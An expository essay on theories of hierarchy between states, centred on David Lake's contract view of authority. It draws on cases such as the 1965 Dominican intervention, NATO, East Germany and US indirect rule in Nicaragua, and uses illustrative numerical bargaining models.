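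Krasner also outlined a trust for countries rich in oil or minerals. Companies would pay all the revenue into an account abroad, and the host government and the World Bank would each name half of the directors who approved spending from it. Much of the money would have to go to social welfare.

Krasner suggested that rich democracies could press a ruler who lives off oil money to accept such a trust by refusing to import anything produced without one. The ruler would then get supervised money or none. By Krasner's own definitions this is closer to coercion than to contract, since the importers would remove the option of selling freely. He accepted that some arrangements might begin under duress, but thought that in the long run they would need support at home, which outsiders could help to win by providing better government than people had before.

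## The contract view: obedience in exchange for order

Krasner hopes that better government could win support for an imposed arrangement. Lake builds a general theory on the similar idea that rulers earn the right to command by supplying order, and keep that right only as long as they keep supplying it.

People who think authority must come from a lawful institution usually have constitutional government in mind. In an interview excerpted in Millennium (2012), Lake answered them by asking who enforces a constitution. A court can order a president to leave office, but soldiers and officials must choose to obey the court, and no higher power can make them. If a constitution binds people only as far as they accept it, domestic authority also rests on acceptance. The comparison makes authority between states seem less strange. That authority still seems less secure, because a president who defies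 the constitution faces millions of people who grew up taking it for granted, and few arrangements between states have that kind of support. *Rightful Rules* (Lake 2010) applies the same account to the World Trade Organization and to credit-rating agencies, which are not states.

### What each side gives

Lake defines order as the protection of persons, property and promises. He takes this definition from Hedley Bull, whose book *The Anarchical Society* (1977) described order as a pattern of activity that sustains the basic goals of social life. The protection need not be complete; property, for example, only has to be safe from constant or unlimited challenges. Order in this sense also need not be fair. A region could still meet Bull's conditions if one power settled every quarrel in its own favor and the settlements held.

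A dominant state can supply order by deterring attacks on a subordinate, restraining its neighbors, upholding trade rules and helping to settle disputes. The subordinate gives up some choices in return. Citizens who accept foreign bases also accept limits on their foreign policy and the risk that the dominant state will pull them into its wars. When the United States fought Iraq from Saudi territory in 1991, for example, Saudi Arabia became a target. Lake reports that subordinate states spend less on defense and trade more, so they seem to get something for what they give up. Because they also have to trust the dominant state not to abuse its position, restraint matters to the theory.

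Mercenaries also supply protection, but their customers owe them only wages. Lake's subordinate state owes obedience to commands it has not yet heard, and it accepts that the dominant state may punish it for refusing. Not every duty brings a right to punish, since someone who has promised to visit a friend has a duty to go, but the friend may not drag him there. A right to punish is easier to defend in the case of order, because a protector can rarely withhold order from those who contribute nothing. If warships clear a sea of pirates, every merchant sails more safely, including those whose governments refused to help. If governments could refuse without penalty, many would, and the patrols might end. Those who want the patrols therefore have a reason to accept penalties for shirking, even if they could be penalized themselves. Most taxpayers want the state to pursue tax evaders for much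 the same reason.

The exchange also explains why authority covers only some actions, since subordinates accept the commands that order requires. During the Cold War, the United States could plausibly tell a state under its protection not to host Soviet missiles, because the missiles would endanger everyone else it protected. It had no comparable claim over that state's school curriculum. Many real disputes fall somewhere in between, and the theory does not specify who decides them. Officials in Washington could see a Central American land reform as a first step toward communism and therefore a matter of security, but a landless peasant would have disagreed.

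### Why one subordinate's acceptance is not enough

In Lake's account, a ruler cannot have authority over just one subject, because punishment works only when most other people help or stand aside. A city's police can arrest one reckless driver, but they could not enforce the law if every driver denied their right to stop cars. Lake thinks the same holds among states. If enough states in a region accept a dominant state's authority, their support lets it enforce its rules against a state that does not.

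Cuba is one of Lake's examples. After its revolution Cuba rejected American leadership, and Washington set out to punish it. In 1962 the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional association for the Americas, declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system, with only Cuba voting against. The OAS unanimously backed the quarantine of Cuba during the missile crisis, and in 1964 it voted to cut diplomatic relations and most trade. Lake argues that such backing can preserve a dominant state's authority in weakened form, even over a country where most people reject it.

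This result is odd for a theory in which the ruled confer authority, because the governments that voted against Cuba did not represent Cubans. An election binds a citizen who backed the losing side because she belongs to the same political community as the winners. It is much less clear that Cubans shared a political community with Brazilians and Hondurans. If they did not, the votes gave the United States the neighbors' permission to coerce Cuba, but not authority over Cubans.

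### The price of protection

The terms of such a bargain depend on what the weaker state could do without it. A small example shows this, using invented numbers that do not come from Lake.

Suppose a weak state values the order that a strong state can supply at 100. It can hand over control of its policy one area at a time, perhaps alliances first and then its currency, and each area costs it 10 in lost autonomy. Its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it refuses and fends for itself, is worth 55. It accepts the bargain when

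value of order − cost of lost autonomy > outside option.

Giving up four areas leaves the weak state with 60, which is more than the 55 it would have without a deal. Giving up five would leave it with only 50, so it would refuse. The strong state gains 12 from each area it controls and loses 30 by providing protection, so it would refuse two areas, which bring in 24, but accept three, which bring in 36. The two states can therefore agree on three or four areas, and the final number depends on bargaining.

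Now suppose a hostile neighbor appears and the weak state's outside option falls to 15. The table compares the best deal the strong state can get in each case.

| | Outside option 55 | Outside option 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas the weak state gives up | 4 | 8 |
| What the weak state is left with | 60 | 20 |
| Strong state's gain after costs | 18 | 66 |

The strong state supplies the same protection at the same cost but gains more than three times as much. The most it can demand in autonomy is the value of order to the weak state minus the value of the weak state's outside option. If that option gets worse, the strong state can demand correspondingly more autonomy.

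The weak state agrees in both cases, and by the same test it would agree again tomorrow. But this inequality has no term for duty, and someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint also prefers paying to refusing. A sense of duty might become visible if the outside option later improved. Suppose the weak state has given up four areas, which leaves it with 60, and its outside option rises to 65. A state that obeyed only because it had no better choice should ask for new terms or leave. A state that stayed on the old terms might feel a duty, although habit or fear of punishment could also explain why it stayed.

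A lack of good alternatives does not rule out legitimate authority either. Few people chose their government, and for most, living without one would be dreadful, yet many think their government has a right to tax them.

### Why hierarchies cluster by region

The example has only one subordinate, but a state that dominates one country in a region often dominates several. Lake explains this partly by order spilling over borders. A protector that deters an aggressor on behalf of one country also makes the country next door safer, so that neighbor has little reason to accept the protector's authority. If it already gets order worth 95 without giving up control of any policy, giving up even one area would leave it worse off.

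The dominant state would like the neighbor to contribute in return for this benefit, and Lake describes how it can apply pressure. It can threaten to side with its existing subordinate in quarrels with the neighbor or, at the extreme, threaten force. After the Second World War, the United States protected West Germany, which also made the rest of Western Europe safer. American officials feared that the other Europeans would leave the cost to the United States, so they insisted on an article in the North Atlantic Treaty that committed members to self-help and mutual aid. They also had strong leverage, since the United States could rearm Germany on its own if the others did not cooperate.

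Lake's second reason is economies of scale, since the same fleets, aircraft and bases can serve a whole region. American bases in Panama, for example, also let the United States train and supply the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. Suppose that 20 of the 30 units it costs to protect a country in the example pay for a fleet that can serve two countries. Protecting both then costs 40 rather than 60, and the strong state can break even by taking two areas of policy from each instead of three. Subordinates can therefore get more order for less sovereignty, as Lake concludes, but the strong state doesn't have to pass on the savings. The most it can demand still depends on the subordinates' outside options, so without a rival protector it may keep the savings for itself.

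He considers the third reason, mutual legitimation, perhaps the most important. Each state that accepts the dominant state's role makes it easier to enforce rules on the others.

Lake compared regions around 2000 and found that the two most peaceful, North America and Western Europe, also had high levels of American hierarchy. South Asia, the Middle East and southern Africa had little of it, and states there had more reason to fear war. The main exception he notes is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which developed into a security organization largely outside American control, mostly after US forces left Vietnam. Lake acknowledges that the pattern is a correlation. The United States may have found it easier to keep its position in regions that were already calm.

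The comparison also leaves out much of what Bull meant by order. It ranks regions by the danger of war between states, so North America, which here includes Central America, is among the most orderly regions in the world, even though Guatemala's civil war killed an estimated 200,000 people.

### The Dominican Republic in 1965

Lake's main example of mutual legitimation comes from the same region. It is an American intervention that other governments in the hemisphere endorsed. Rafael Trujillo had ruled the Dominican Republic for about thirty years when he was assassinated in 1961. O'Konski (2021) recounts in *Tepid Partners* that the country then elected Juan Bosch, a left-of-center writer, and that the military overthrew him after seven months. In April 1965, part of the army rebelled to bring him back. The rebels, who called themselves Constitutionalists, armed civilians in the capital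 and fought conservative generals.

President Lyndon Johnson feared a second Cuba. On April 28 he landed about 500 marines, officially to evacuate Americans. The OAS met through the following night and called for a ceasefire. Minutes after the meeting ended, US airborne troops began to arrive. O'Konski puts the deployment at some 20,000. Within days the OAS agreed to create an Inter-American Peace Force, and a Brazilian general later took command of it.

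Lake treats this as a case in which subordinate states approved a dominant state's enforcement. He concedes that the Latin American contingent was small but thinks it mattered symbolically. On his reading, an invasion by one state became a regional effort to restore order because governments in the region accepted that the United States had a special responsibility for it.

O'Konski sees the vote as cover for what had already been done. The Organization of American States (1965) recorded 14 votes in favor and five against, with Venezuela abstaining. Approval required two-thirds of the 20 members voting, so 14 was the minimum. One of the 14 votes came from the Dominican delegate, whose government no longer existed. Six Latin American countries sent troops, and O'Konski describes all but Costa Rica as conservative dictatorships where the military ruled or held great power. UN Peacekeeping reports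 that by late June the force consisted of 1,700 Latin Americans and 12,400 Americans. Ellsworth Bunker, the American diplomat who led the peace talks, later called the Brazilian general's authority over US troops "a legalism".

Slater (1969), in *The Organization of American States and the Dominican Crisis*, reports that on May 2 the State Department told its embassy to ask an OAS committee for permission to extend American lines across the capital, which would trap the Constitutionalists against the sea. If the committee refused, the embassy was to make sure the lines were extended anyway. The committee agreed, so the embassy never had to proceed without its consent.

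Senator William Fulbright argued that the landings broke the OAS Charter, and Nanda, in *The United States Action in the 1965 Dominican Crisis*, concluded that force in a mainly internal conflict could not count as self-defense. Relational authority does not depend on law, so a breach of the charter does not refute Lake. The protests of Latin American governments are a bigger problem for him. Venezuela's president complained to Johnson of an "inexplicable disregard of the principles of the inter American system". He was denying that the United States had a right to act as it did, while Lake's theory requires subordinates to believe that it had that right.

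Even the votes in favor are ambiguous, because a government could support the joint force while opposing the invasion. O'Konski suggests that Latin American governments saw the force as a way to reduce the number of US troops and gain some say over the outcome.

But some of the evidence favors Lake. El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua complained that the United States was doing too little against the rebels. Constitutionalist officials told the American embassy that, whatever they said in public, they wanted the force to stay for a long time. Bosch, who lost the 1966 election, campaigned for the force's immediate withdrawal but privately let it be known that if he won he would want it to stay for at least eighteen months. Slater also had the impression that OAS involvement did more than anything else to moderate American policy.

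Bosch and his allies presumably wanted protection from the Dominican generals, who had already overthrown him once. Bosch's side could value the troops for that reason without thinking the United States had a right to send them. The episode suggests that Washington wanted approval badly enough to accept a foreign commander, at least on paper, and that several governments welcomed its protection. It is much weaker evidence that the region as a whole recognized an American right to intervene.

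### Who agrees, and to what

*The role of international authority in Lake's hierarchical "scheme" of world politics* identifies voluntary consent as both the basis of the theory and its most controversial part. In 1965 it was hard to tell whose consent the United States had. Lake's contract is with the citizens of the subordinate state, but governments cast the votes and sent the troops, and most of those that sent troops were dictatorships. Lake allows that citizens may grant authority merely by acquiescing in foreign bases, but acquiescence under a dictatorship is weak evidence of consent.

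Lake's later book, *Indirect Rule*, puts more emphasis on the allied elites through whom a dominant state governs. Its chapter on the region, *Hierarchy in the Caribbean and Central America* (2024), also covers resistance and anti-Americanism. Zürn (2025), in *Forms of Hierarchy in International Relations*, credits the book with showing that the international institutions founded after 1945 reflected inequality rather than a contract among equals. Inequality alone does not void a contract, since employers and workers are seldom equals either. But it does affect how much the weaker state gives up, as the invented example shows, and a state can give up so much that calling the deal voluntary becomes misleading.

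A protector may also have created the danger it protects against. The sociologist Charles Tilly compared early European states to protection rackets for this reason. In the example, the fall in the weak state's outside option raised the strong state's gain from 18 to 66. If the strong state could cause that fall by secretly arming the hostile neighbor at a cost of 10, it would come out 38 ahead. It would not need to threaten the weak state, which would ask for protection voluntarily. Visible coercion is therefore a poor guide to how free the bargain was. Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, objects more generally to distinguishing types of hegemon by coercion, an approach he finds appealing but unsatisfactory.

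Lake's account of clustering includes a mild form of this tactic, since the dominant state recruits neighbors by threatening to take sides against them. The objection weakens the contract view more for the Caribbean and Central America, where Lake finds American dominance especially strong, than for Western Europe. The United States did not create the Soviet army, and Western Europeans had their own reasons to fear it. Around the Caribbean, the American army was usually the foreign army most likely to invade.

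Even a fair and valuable bargain might not produce a sense of duty. People rely on their electricity company every day without thinking that it has the right to give them orders. Slater borrows a possible explanation of how duty could develop from the political scientist David Easton, who thought that if an organization keeps meeting people's demands, they eventually become attached to it regardless of each new benefit. Dominicans did not respond to the OAS that way. In the Constitutionalist zone, people greeted the small United Nations observer team with cries of "UN si, OEA no" (OEA is the Spanish abbreviation for the OAS). The OAS's own human rights commission was very popular, but it took care to distinguish itself from the rest of the organization and did not fly the OAS flag.

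In theory, duty should matter most when a subordinate benefits from the relationship overall but not from a particular command, such as an order to join a distant war. Lake points out that nearly all Latin American states followed the United States into the two world wars, often without any immediate interest in the fighting, and he takes this as a sign of respect for its authority. But many contributed few or no resources. A government that felt no duty and only wanted to stay on good terms with Washington would also have had good reason to declare war.

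## Forms of hierarchy from alliance to empire

Many hierarchies don't require subordinates to join the dominant state's distant wars, which is one of the heavier demands it can make. Some subordinates only have to avoid aligning with a rival. Others let a foreign power run most of their defense or, in effect, set their interest rates. Lake classifies these arrangements by which decisions the subordinate has given up. Other scholars focus on the ties among a dominant state's subordinates, or on what keeps their governments in office, and sometimes classify the same country quite differently.

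### Two scales

Lake uses separate scales for security and economics, and an empire is high on both.

| Form | What the subordinate no longer decides |
|---|---|
| *Security* | |
| Diplomacy | Nothing |
| Sphere of influence | Whether to ally with another great power |
| Protectorate | Broad areas of defense and foreign policy |
| *Economics* | |
| Market exchange | Nothing |
| Economic zone | Whether to do business with another great power |
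| Dependency | Broad areas of economic policy, such as the money supply |
| *Both* | |
| Empire | Broad areas of security and economic policy |

The Rio Pact, a 1947 defense treaty, bound many Latin American countries to the United States, their only great-power ally. Lake quotes the historian David Green, who described the result as "a militarily closed hemisphere under United States domination". These countries could still decide whether to fight, and Colombia was the only one in Latin America that sent troops to the Korean War.

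In Western Europe, the two kinds of hierarchy rose together but declined at different times. Under the postwar Bretton Woods monetary system, the main Western European governments fixed their currencies to the dollar, which gave the United States leverage over their monetary policies. The United States also insisted that they end imperial preference, the favorable trade terms within colonial empires. On Lake's account, this economic hierarchy had disappeared by the early 1970s, as the United States abandoned fixed exchange rates, largely for domestic reasons. American troops stayed, and their numbers began to fall only after 1991.

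### Why a strong state might not want an empire

Lake originally arranged the forms on a single line, from alliance through protectorate and informal empire to formal empire. In *Anarchy, Hierarchy, and the Variety of International Relations* (1996), he asked why the United States formed an alliance in Western Europe after 1945 while the Soviet Union, which faced similar security problems, built an informal empire in Eastern Europe.

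His answer borrows from the economics of firms. A carmaker that needs engines can buy them on the open market, sign a long contract with a supplier, or buy the supplier. No contract covers every situation, so someone must decide what happens when, say, the price of steel doubles. Economists call the right to make such decisions a residual right of control. Two independent firms each keep their own, but a carmaker that owns its supplier holds the supplier's rights too. Similarly, allies each decide how to respond to events their treaty doesn't cover, while in an empire the dominant state decides.

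Student notes on the article, Wikisum's *Lake*, list several ways in which a partner can behave opportunistically. It can shirk its share of the work, abandon the dominant state in a crisis, start a war and drag the dominant state in, or hold out for better terms once the dominant state depends on it. More hierarchy makes all of this less likely, but it costs more to govern. The dominant state has more to monitor, and it must either pay the subordinate to submit or force it to. The total cost of an arrangement is therefore

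*pL* + *g*,

where *p* is the chance of a betrayal, *L* is the damage it would do, and *g* is the cost of governing. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which a betrayal would cost the dominant state 100.

| | Alliance | Protectorate | Empire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of betrayal | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected loss | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Cost of governing | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Total cost | 35 | 30 | 52 |

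The protectorate has the lowest total of expected losses and governing costs. Moving from an alliance to a protectorate reduces expected losses by 20 but adds 15 to governing costs. Moving on to an empire reduces expected losses by only another 8 and adds another 30 to governing costs. If a betrayal would cause a loss of 50 instead of 100, the totals would be 20 for an alliance, 25 for a protectorate and 51 for an empire, so the dominant state should choose an alliance even if it could easily conquer its partner.

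Now suppose a betrayal would again cost 100, but the dominant state's army already occupies the country, so the three forms cost only 5, 10 and 15 to govern. The totals are 35, 20 and 17, and an empire is cheapest.

In Lake's account, the Red Army was spread across Eastern Europe after the war because it had fought its way through, and until 1956 Moscow extracted considerable resources from the region, which offset the cost of running it. Most governments there would have been unreliable allies if left free, since they feared the Soviet Union more than the West. Western Europe, by contrast, depended so heavily on American money and arms that Washington had little fear that it would defect. To rule it, the United States would have had to turn on its own allies and govern them from across an ocean.

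The explanation fits the two cases that prompted it, but that is a weak test, and Lake warned that better tests would be hard to find. The explanation depends on the costs leaders expected, and nobody can observe what the forms they rejected would have cost. West Germany is a modest further test. The American army occupied it after the war, much as the Soviet army occupied the East, and the United States did take on significant authority there.

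Lake developed the argument in *Entangling Relations* (1999), where he also considered how much a state saves by pooling its defense with others. A state that saves little can do without partners. *Indirect Rule* still relies on governance costs, together with the "specific assets" a dominant state has at risk. These are investments that lose much of their value if a particular partner turns hostile, as the Panama Canal would have for the United States. In the formula, specific assets raise *L*.

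The formula omits duty, but a sense of duty to obey would lower *g*, because people who accept a ruler need less watching, paying and threatening. So even a selfish dominant state has a reason to want its rule accepted. By the same reasoning, the subordinate's wishes matter to the dominant state only because satisfying or overriding them takes resources.

### The bargain behind NATO

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 reads like a pact between equals. An attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each member decides for itself how to respond. Lake finds the hierarchy mostly in the arrangements that developed around this promise.

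The United States had insisted on Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the clause on self-help and mutual aid. It promised the Europeans access to American weapons and money, which they badly needed. But in 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told Britain and France that his government was not considering another Lend-Lease, the wartime program that had supplied American allies mostly without payment. NATO later set up an Annual Review that required governments to justify any shortfall from their defense targets.

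Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty binds every member equally, so by itself it creates no hierarchy. Lake emphasizes the command structure more. Dwight Eisenhower became the first Supreme Allied Commander in Europe, and other American generals followed him in the post. A French or Dutch division assigned to NATO would thus have fought under an officer who reported to the US president.

Lake thinks the bases may have mattered even more. Under the Mutual Defense Assistance Act of 1949, countries that wanted American military aid had to grant the United States facilities and operating rights on their territory, on terms Washington negotiated separately with each government. A base can draw its host into the dominant state's wars, but it can also restrain the host. American troops near South Korea's northern border, for example, protected the South and made it harder for the South to provoke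 the North.

European governments gave up much of the control over how they would fight a war against the Soviet Union, but they kept control over much else. France fought in Algeria, and Portugal elsewhere in Africa, without American direction. Leaders on both sides of the Atlantic supported the bargain, and most of the European leaders had won free elections, so their consent is better evidence of acceptance than the votes of the Latin American dictatorships in 1965. But the European governments were also poor, frightened and worried about German rearmament, and the United States could use this against them.

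### East Germany and informal empire

The Soviet Union also had an alliance treaty, the Warsaw Pact of 1955. It promised respect for its members' independence, so a reader with only the two treaties might have trouble telling which alliance was an empire. In *Hierarchy under anarchy*, Wendt and Friedheim (1995) call this combination of formal equality and actual control informal empire, and try to explain it using the case of East Germany.

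Wendt and Friedheim start from sovereignty as exclusive authority over a territory, with internal and external sides. East Germany gradually gained external sovereignty. Moscow declared it sovereign in the mid-1950s, and it joined the United Nations in 1973. Its internal sovereignty, or control over its own affairs, lagged far behind. Soviet tanks put down a workers' uprising in 1953, and several hundred thousand Soviet troops stayed in the country until after the Cold War. In 1971 Erich Honecker replaced Walter Ulbricht as leader of the ruling party, after first securing the support of the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

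Wendt and Friedheim argue that two common assumptions lead scholars to take the formal equality of such states too seriously. Materialists assume that authority cannot exist between sovereign states, so they look only at military and economic strength. Rationalists assume that each state determines its own interests, so they take what it wants as given and ask only how it bargains.

The second assumption is especially doubtful for East Germany. Socialism was the main reason for having a second German state, as the party theorist Otto Reinhold pointed out in 1989, and only the Soviet Union could guarantee it. East Germany's leaders could therefore want what Moscow wanted without being threatened. Their preferences came out of the relationship, so it would be misleading to treat them as formed before any bargaining.

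In East Germany, this may have amounted to authority among party officials, some of whom had spent years in exile in Moscow and accepted Soviet leadership of the communist movement. Authority is much harder to find among the population. Millions of people left for the West before the Berlin Wall closed the last easy way out in 1961, and the regime fell in 1989 after losing Soviet protection. Even if party officials did accept Soviet authority, that would not be the authority Lake describes, which rests on a contract with a country's citizens.

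### Hegemony, empire and the shape of the network

In *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, the political scientists Daniel Nexon and Thomas Wright (2007) identify two features that distinguish the structure of empires. The dominant state, or core, governs its peripheries through local intermediaries, and it makes a different bargain with each periphery. Under hegemony, one state also leads, but the others largely govern themselves, deal directly with one another, and live under more uniform rules.

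These features give an empire the shape of a wheel without a rim. Each periphery is tied to the core, but little or nothing connects the peripheries to each other. An empire with five peripheries has five ties to the core, while the ten possible ties among the peripheries are weak or missing.

The missing ties between peripheries make it possible to divide and rule. One province might pay heavy taxes but keep its own courts, while another pays little but has foreign judges. Because they have different grievances, they are unlikely to rebel over the same thing at the same time. Because they have few dealings with each other, neither can easily coordinate a revolt with the other or find out what terms the other got. If one rebels, the core can send its whole army there, perhaps with recruits from the second province, and offer a third province lower taxes to stay quiet. A core that can suppress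 only one revolt at a time can still hold several peripheries, as long as the revolts don't coincide. In an ordinary system of states, an attack on one would alarm the others and might lead them to balance against the attacker. Nexon and Wright argue that divide and rule replaces this balancing in empires.

This arrangement makes an empire harder to justify, however. A ruler might promise the landlords of one province that their estates are safe and the peasants of another that they will get land, and both promises may work until each province learns what the other was promised. The lack of ties between subordinates also weakens the backing they give a dominant state when it punishes one of them, which Lake considers an especially important support. When Latin American governments voted to isolate Cuba, they acted through a common organization with common rules, which is closer to what Nexon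 and Wright call hegemony.

In a comment under Crooked Timber's *cooley on nexonwright on empires* (2007), the economist John Quiggin objected that this contrast was the opposite of what he would expect. He wrote that the Roman and British empires at their peaks claimed to apply one set of rules everywhere, and divided and ruled only outside their borders. Rome fits this description fairly well after 212, when the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all its free inhabitants. Britain does not fit it, because it left Canada to govern itself and ruled much of India through separate agreements with several hundred princes. Nexon could still accept some exceptions, because he treats hegemony and empire as ideal types that real cases mix.

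### Conflicting labels for postwar Western Europe

The American position in Western Europe has had several labels, two of them from Lake. In 1996 he classed it as an alliance, near the anarchic end of his continuum. By 2009 he thought the region had formed a sphere of influence, clearly in the early postwar years and most likely until the end of the Cold War. He seems to have changed the label more because he changed the comparison than because of new facts. Belgium in 1955 looks like a free partner of the United States when compared with East Germany, but subordinate when compared with neutral Sweden. The two accounts also emphasize different kinds of opportunism, desertion and shirking. Washington had little reason to fear that the Europeans would desert, but plenty of reason to fear that they would shirk.

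Nexon, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, called relations with Europe a terrible place to look for an American empire, and rejected the historian Linda Colley's description of Britain as a client of the United States. He did, however, consider American relations with occupied Germany and Japan imperial.

West Germany and Japan show why Lake's scale and Nexon and Wright's network can give different answers. By the late 1950s both hosted large American forces and depended on the United States for their defense, so they would be close together on Lake's security scale. But West Germany belonged to NATO and shared a common market with its neighbors, whereas Japan had a separate treaty with Washington and no military alliance with the other Asian countries the United States protected. The American network in Asia was much closer to a wheel without a rim. That structure alone did not make it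 an empire, since Japan's voters chose their own government.

Some of these disagreements are therefore only about which feature of a relationship to describe. But whether Western European governments were free to defy Washington is a factual question, though a hard one. Nexon points out that hegemony and informal empire look very similar while everyone follows the unwritten rules, and the difference often appears only when a subordinate breaks a rule and the dominant state punishes it.

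Western Europe's record on this test is mixed. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States refused to help Britain defend the pound until it agreed to withdraw. In the same weeks, Soviet tanks crushed Hungary's government days after it announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. Ten years later, France left NATO's integrated command and told American troops to leave, which they did. Leaving clearly did less harm to France than to Hungary. France may have had unusually little to lose, because it had its own nuclear weapons and neighbors that the United States would defend anyway.

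## Rule through allied elites in the subordinate state

France could send American troops home in 1966 partly because its government did not need them to stay in office. Adolfo Díaz, a former employee of an American mining company who became president of Nicaragua in 1911, relied on American troops to keep power. In 1912 his war minister and the rival Liberal Party rose against him. At his request, the United States landed more than 2,000 marines and sailors, who defeated the revolt, and about 100 marines stayed in the capital until 1925. In 1914 his government sold the United States exclusive rights to build a canal across Nicaragua, which kept other powers from building one to compete with the Panama Canal.

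While the Senate was considering the treaty, Elihu Root, a US senator and former secretary of state, questioned whether Nicaragua had agreed to this or only Díaz had. He worried that the government that signed the treaty did not represent Nicaraguans and that the marines were keeping it in office.

Research on hierarchy mostly passed over such doubts because, as the thesis *The domestic consequences of hierarchy in international relations* points out, it treated each state as a single unit. In *Indirect Rule* (2024), Lake divides the subordinate state into groups that want different things. One wants roughly what the dominant state wants but is too weak to get it alone. The dominant state helps this group hold power, and in return the group adopts policies the dominant state prefers.

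### How outside support changes policy

Lake sets out the mechanism as a small model in slides that preview the book. He places policy on a line with the opposition's favorite policy at one end and the dominant state's at the other. Call these 0 and 100, and suppose the allied group wants 60. What the group can achieve alone is

λπ,

where π is the effort it can put into influencing policy and λ is the competence of its leader. With invented values of 80 for π and 0.5 for λ, policy ends up at 40.

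If the dominant state adds support γ, policy moves to

λ(π + γ).

Support worth 40 brings policy to 60, the allied group's preferred point. In Lake's model, this kind of support goes toward suppressing the opposition. The group doesn't want policy to move beyond 60, so the dominant state has to add a side payment of 20 to bring it to 70.

The dominant state and the allied group both gain from this deal. Policy moves 30 points closer to what the dominant state wants. The allied group ends up 10 points from its ideal instead of 20, and it also receives the side payment. The opposition, which could be nine-tenths of the population, ends up 30 points worse off.

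The dominant state will pay for this only if it has enough at stake. If it owns a canal nearby and each point is worth 3 to it, the shift is worth 90 and costs 60. If each point is worth only 1, the shift is worth 30, and the state would do better to leave the country alone.

The dominant state could also invade. Suppose each point is worth 3 to it, and a war has a 90 percent chance of winning it 100 points and otherwise wins it nothing. War is then worth 270 minus the cost of fighting, while indirect rule is worth 210 minus 60, or 150. If fighting would cost less than 120, the allied group must concede more or face an invasion, so it may not be bargaining freely even though it gains from the deal.

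The dominant state can also change the leader. A leader with a competence of 0.6 could bring policy to 60 with support of only 20, so a dominant state that can replace leaders easily has a reason to do it often. If the allied group is strong and competent, and its views are close enough to the dominant state's, it needs no help. Lake calls this domestic rule, and to an observer it looks like friendship between two independent states.

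### Three regions

Lake's slides rate three regions on the model's variables. He marked the ratings for the Middle East as tentative.

| | Caribbean Basin, 1898–1932 | Europe, 1945–1955 | Middle East, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied group's agreement with the US | Moderate | High | Low |
| Allied group's power at home | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high |
| Leader's competence | Low to moderate | High | Moderate |
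| Cost of supporting the group | Low | Moderate | High |
| Cost of replacing the leader | Low | High | Moderate |
| Cost of war to the US | Low | High | Moderate |

The table leaves out the size of the allied group, though Lake's account of legitimacy depends on it. A small group can still be powerful, such as a few landowning families backed by an army. But if it carries out an unpopular policy, it cannot risk a free election, so it has to rule autocratically. A large allied group can win elections, and the subordinate state then appears to accept the dominant state's influence voluntarily.

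According to *Hierarchy in the Caribbean and Central America*, elites around the Caribbean were powerful but could not impose their preferences on the rest of society without American help. Most of the resistance came from the mass public and took the form of anti-Americanism. The chapter also describes appeals to international law. For example, Costa Rica and El Salvador sued Nicaragua in the Central American Court of Justice over the canal treaty and won, but Nicaragua rejected the rulings.

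Lake contrasts Díaz with Konrad Adenauer, who became West Germany's first chancellor in 1949. Adenauer also began with a narrow base, since parliament elected him with exactly the number of votes he needed. Kurt Schumacher, the leader of the opposition Social Democrats, called him the "chancellor of the Allies". Shortly before the 1953 election, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that a defeat for Adenauer would be disastrous. Adenauer's Christian Democrats won that election and in 1957 took just over half the vote. Many Germans wanted a market economy and protection from the Soviet Union, and the government could provide both while doing what Washington wanted.

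In the Arab Middle East, the United States has supported small ruling elites and received little in return. *Hierarchy in the Arab Middle East* (2024), another chapter of Lake's book, describes limited policy concessions, extensive opportunism, and rulers who have sought closer ties with Russia and China. These rulers have a strong bargaining position because their own people dislike the United States. Washington's threat to drop an unhelpful king is weak if his likely successor would be worse for the United States. Supporting the king also gives the opposition more reason to be hostile to the United States, which makes him still harder to drop.

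The Middle East does not fit the theory easily. The theory holds that indirect rule is more likely when governance costs are low, but Lake considers those costs high in the region and still expects indirect rule to continue. Valuable assets such as oil could justify the costs, but the chapter also describes the United States as unsure how to withdraw, which makes its involvement seem less like a calculated choice.

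The political scientist Amaney Jamal attributes Arab resentment of the United States mainly to indirect rule, according to a summary by the USC Center on Public Diplomacy. She accepts that US support for Israel and the "war on terror" affect Arab attitudes, but gives more weight to decades of American support for undemocratic governments. If she is right, people shut out of power should resent the United States much more than those who benefit from the regime do. If the cause is American policy toward Israel, the regime's supporters should be angry too. Fordham, reviewing *Indirect Rule*, credits it with explaining anti-American feeling in allied countries and why the United States promotes democracy only half-heartedly. He also notes that resistance took different forms in the three regions, which suggests to him that other processes are also involved.

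### Brokers and their connections

Lake's model takes the allied group's strength as given. Paul MacDonald, in *Embedded authority*, looks at the relationships that make a group useful to a dominant state. He argues that in hierarchies between states, written rules matter less than informal practices and subtle manipulation, and that a dominant state gets much of its control from its position in a network of ties.

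He uses three terms to describe how this works. Access is the dominant state's ability to reach people who matter locally. Brokerage is the work of intermediaries who connect parties that have few other links. Yoking joins previously separate actors so that they operate together. A dominant state can use these ties to draw on authority that local leaders already have. A villager may obey the president because he is the president, and the president may do what Washington asks. Washington then gets the villager's compliance without the villager accepting, or even knowing about, any American right to command.

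In 1927 the United States began to build a National Guard in Nicaragua, commanded by US marines, to replace forces loyal to rival parties. Anastasio Somoza García had lived in Philadelphia, spoke fluent English and had interpreted for an American envoy. He had also married into a leading Nicaraguan family. Few people knew both Americans and the Nicaraguan elite so well, and he took over the Guard when the marines left in 1933. Three years later he used it to overthrow the president, his wife's uncle.

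A broker has more power when fewer others could do his job. Díaz was fairly easy to replace, because several other Nicaraguan politicians would have competed for American support. The Somozas became much harder to replace by spending four decades making themselves the main link between Washington and Nicaragua's army, which in Lake's terms raised the cost of changing the leader.

New ties among Nicaraguans then helped undo the arrangement. In January 1978, gunmen killed Pedro Joaquín Chamorro, the editor of the main opposition newspaper. Business leaders organized a strike against the regime, and some prominent families began to work with the Sandinistas, leftist rebels they had avoided until then. In July 1979 the Sandinistas took the capital. The United States was still far stronger than Nicaragua, but the group through which it had ruled no longer controlled the country.

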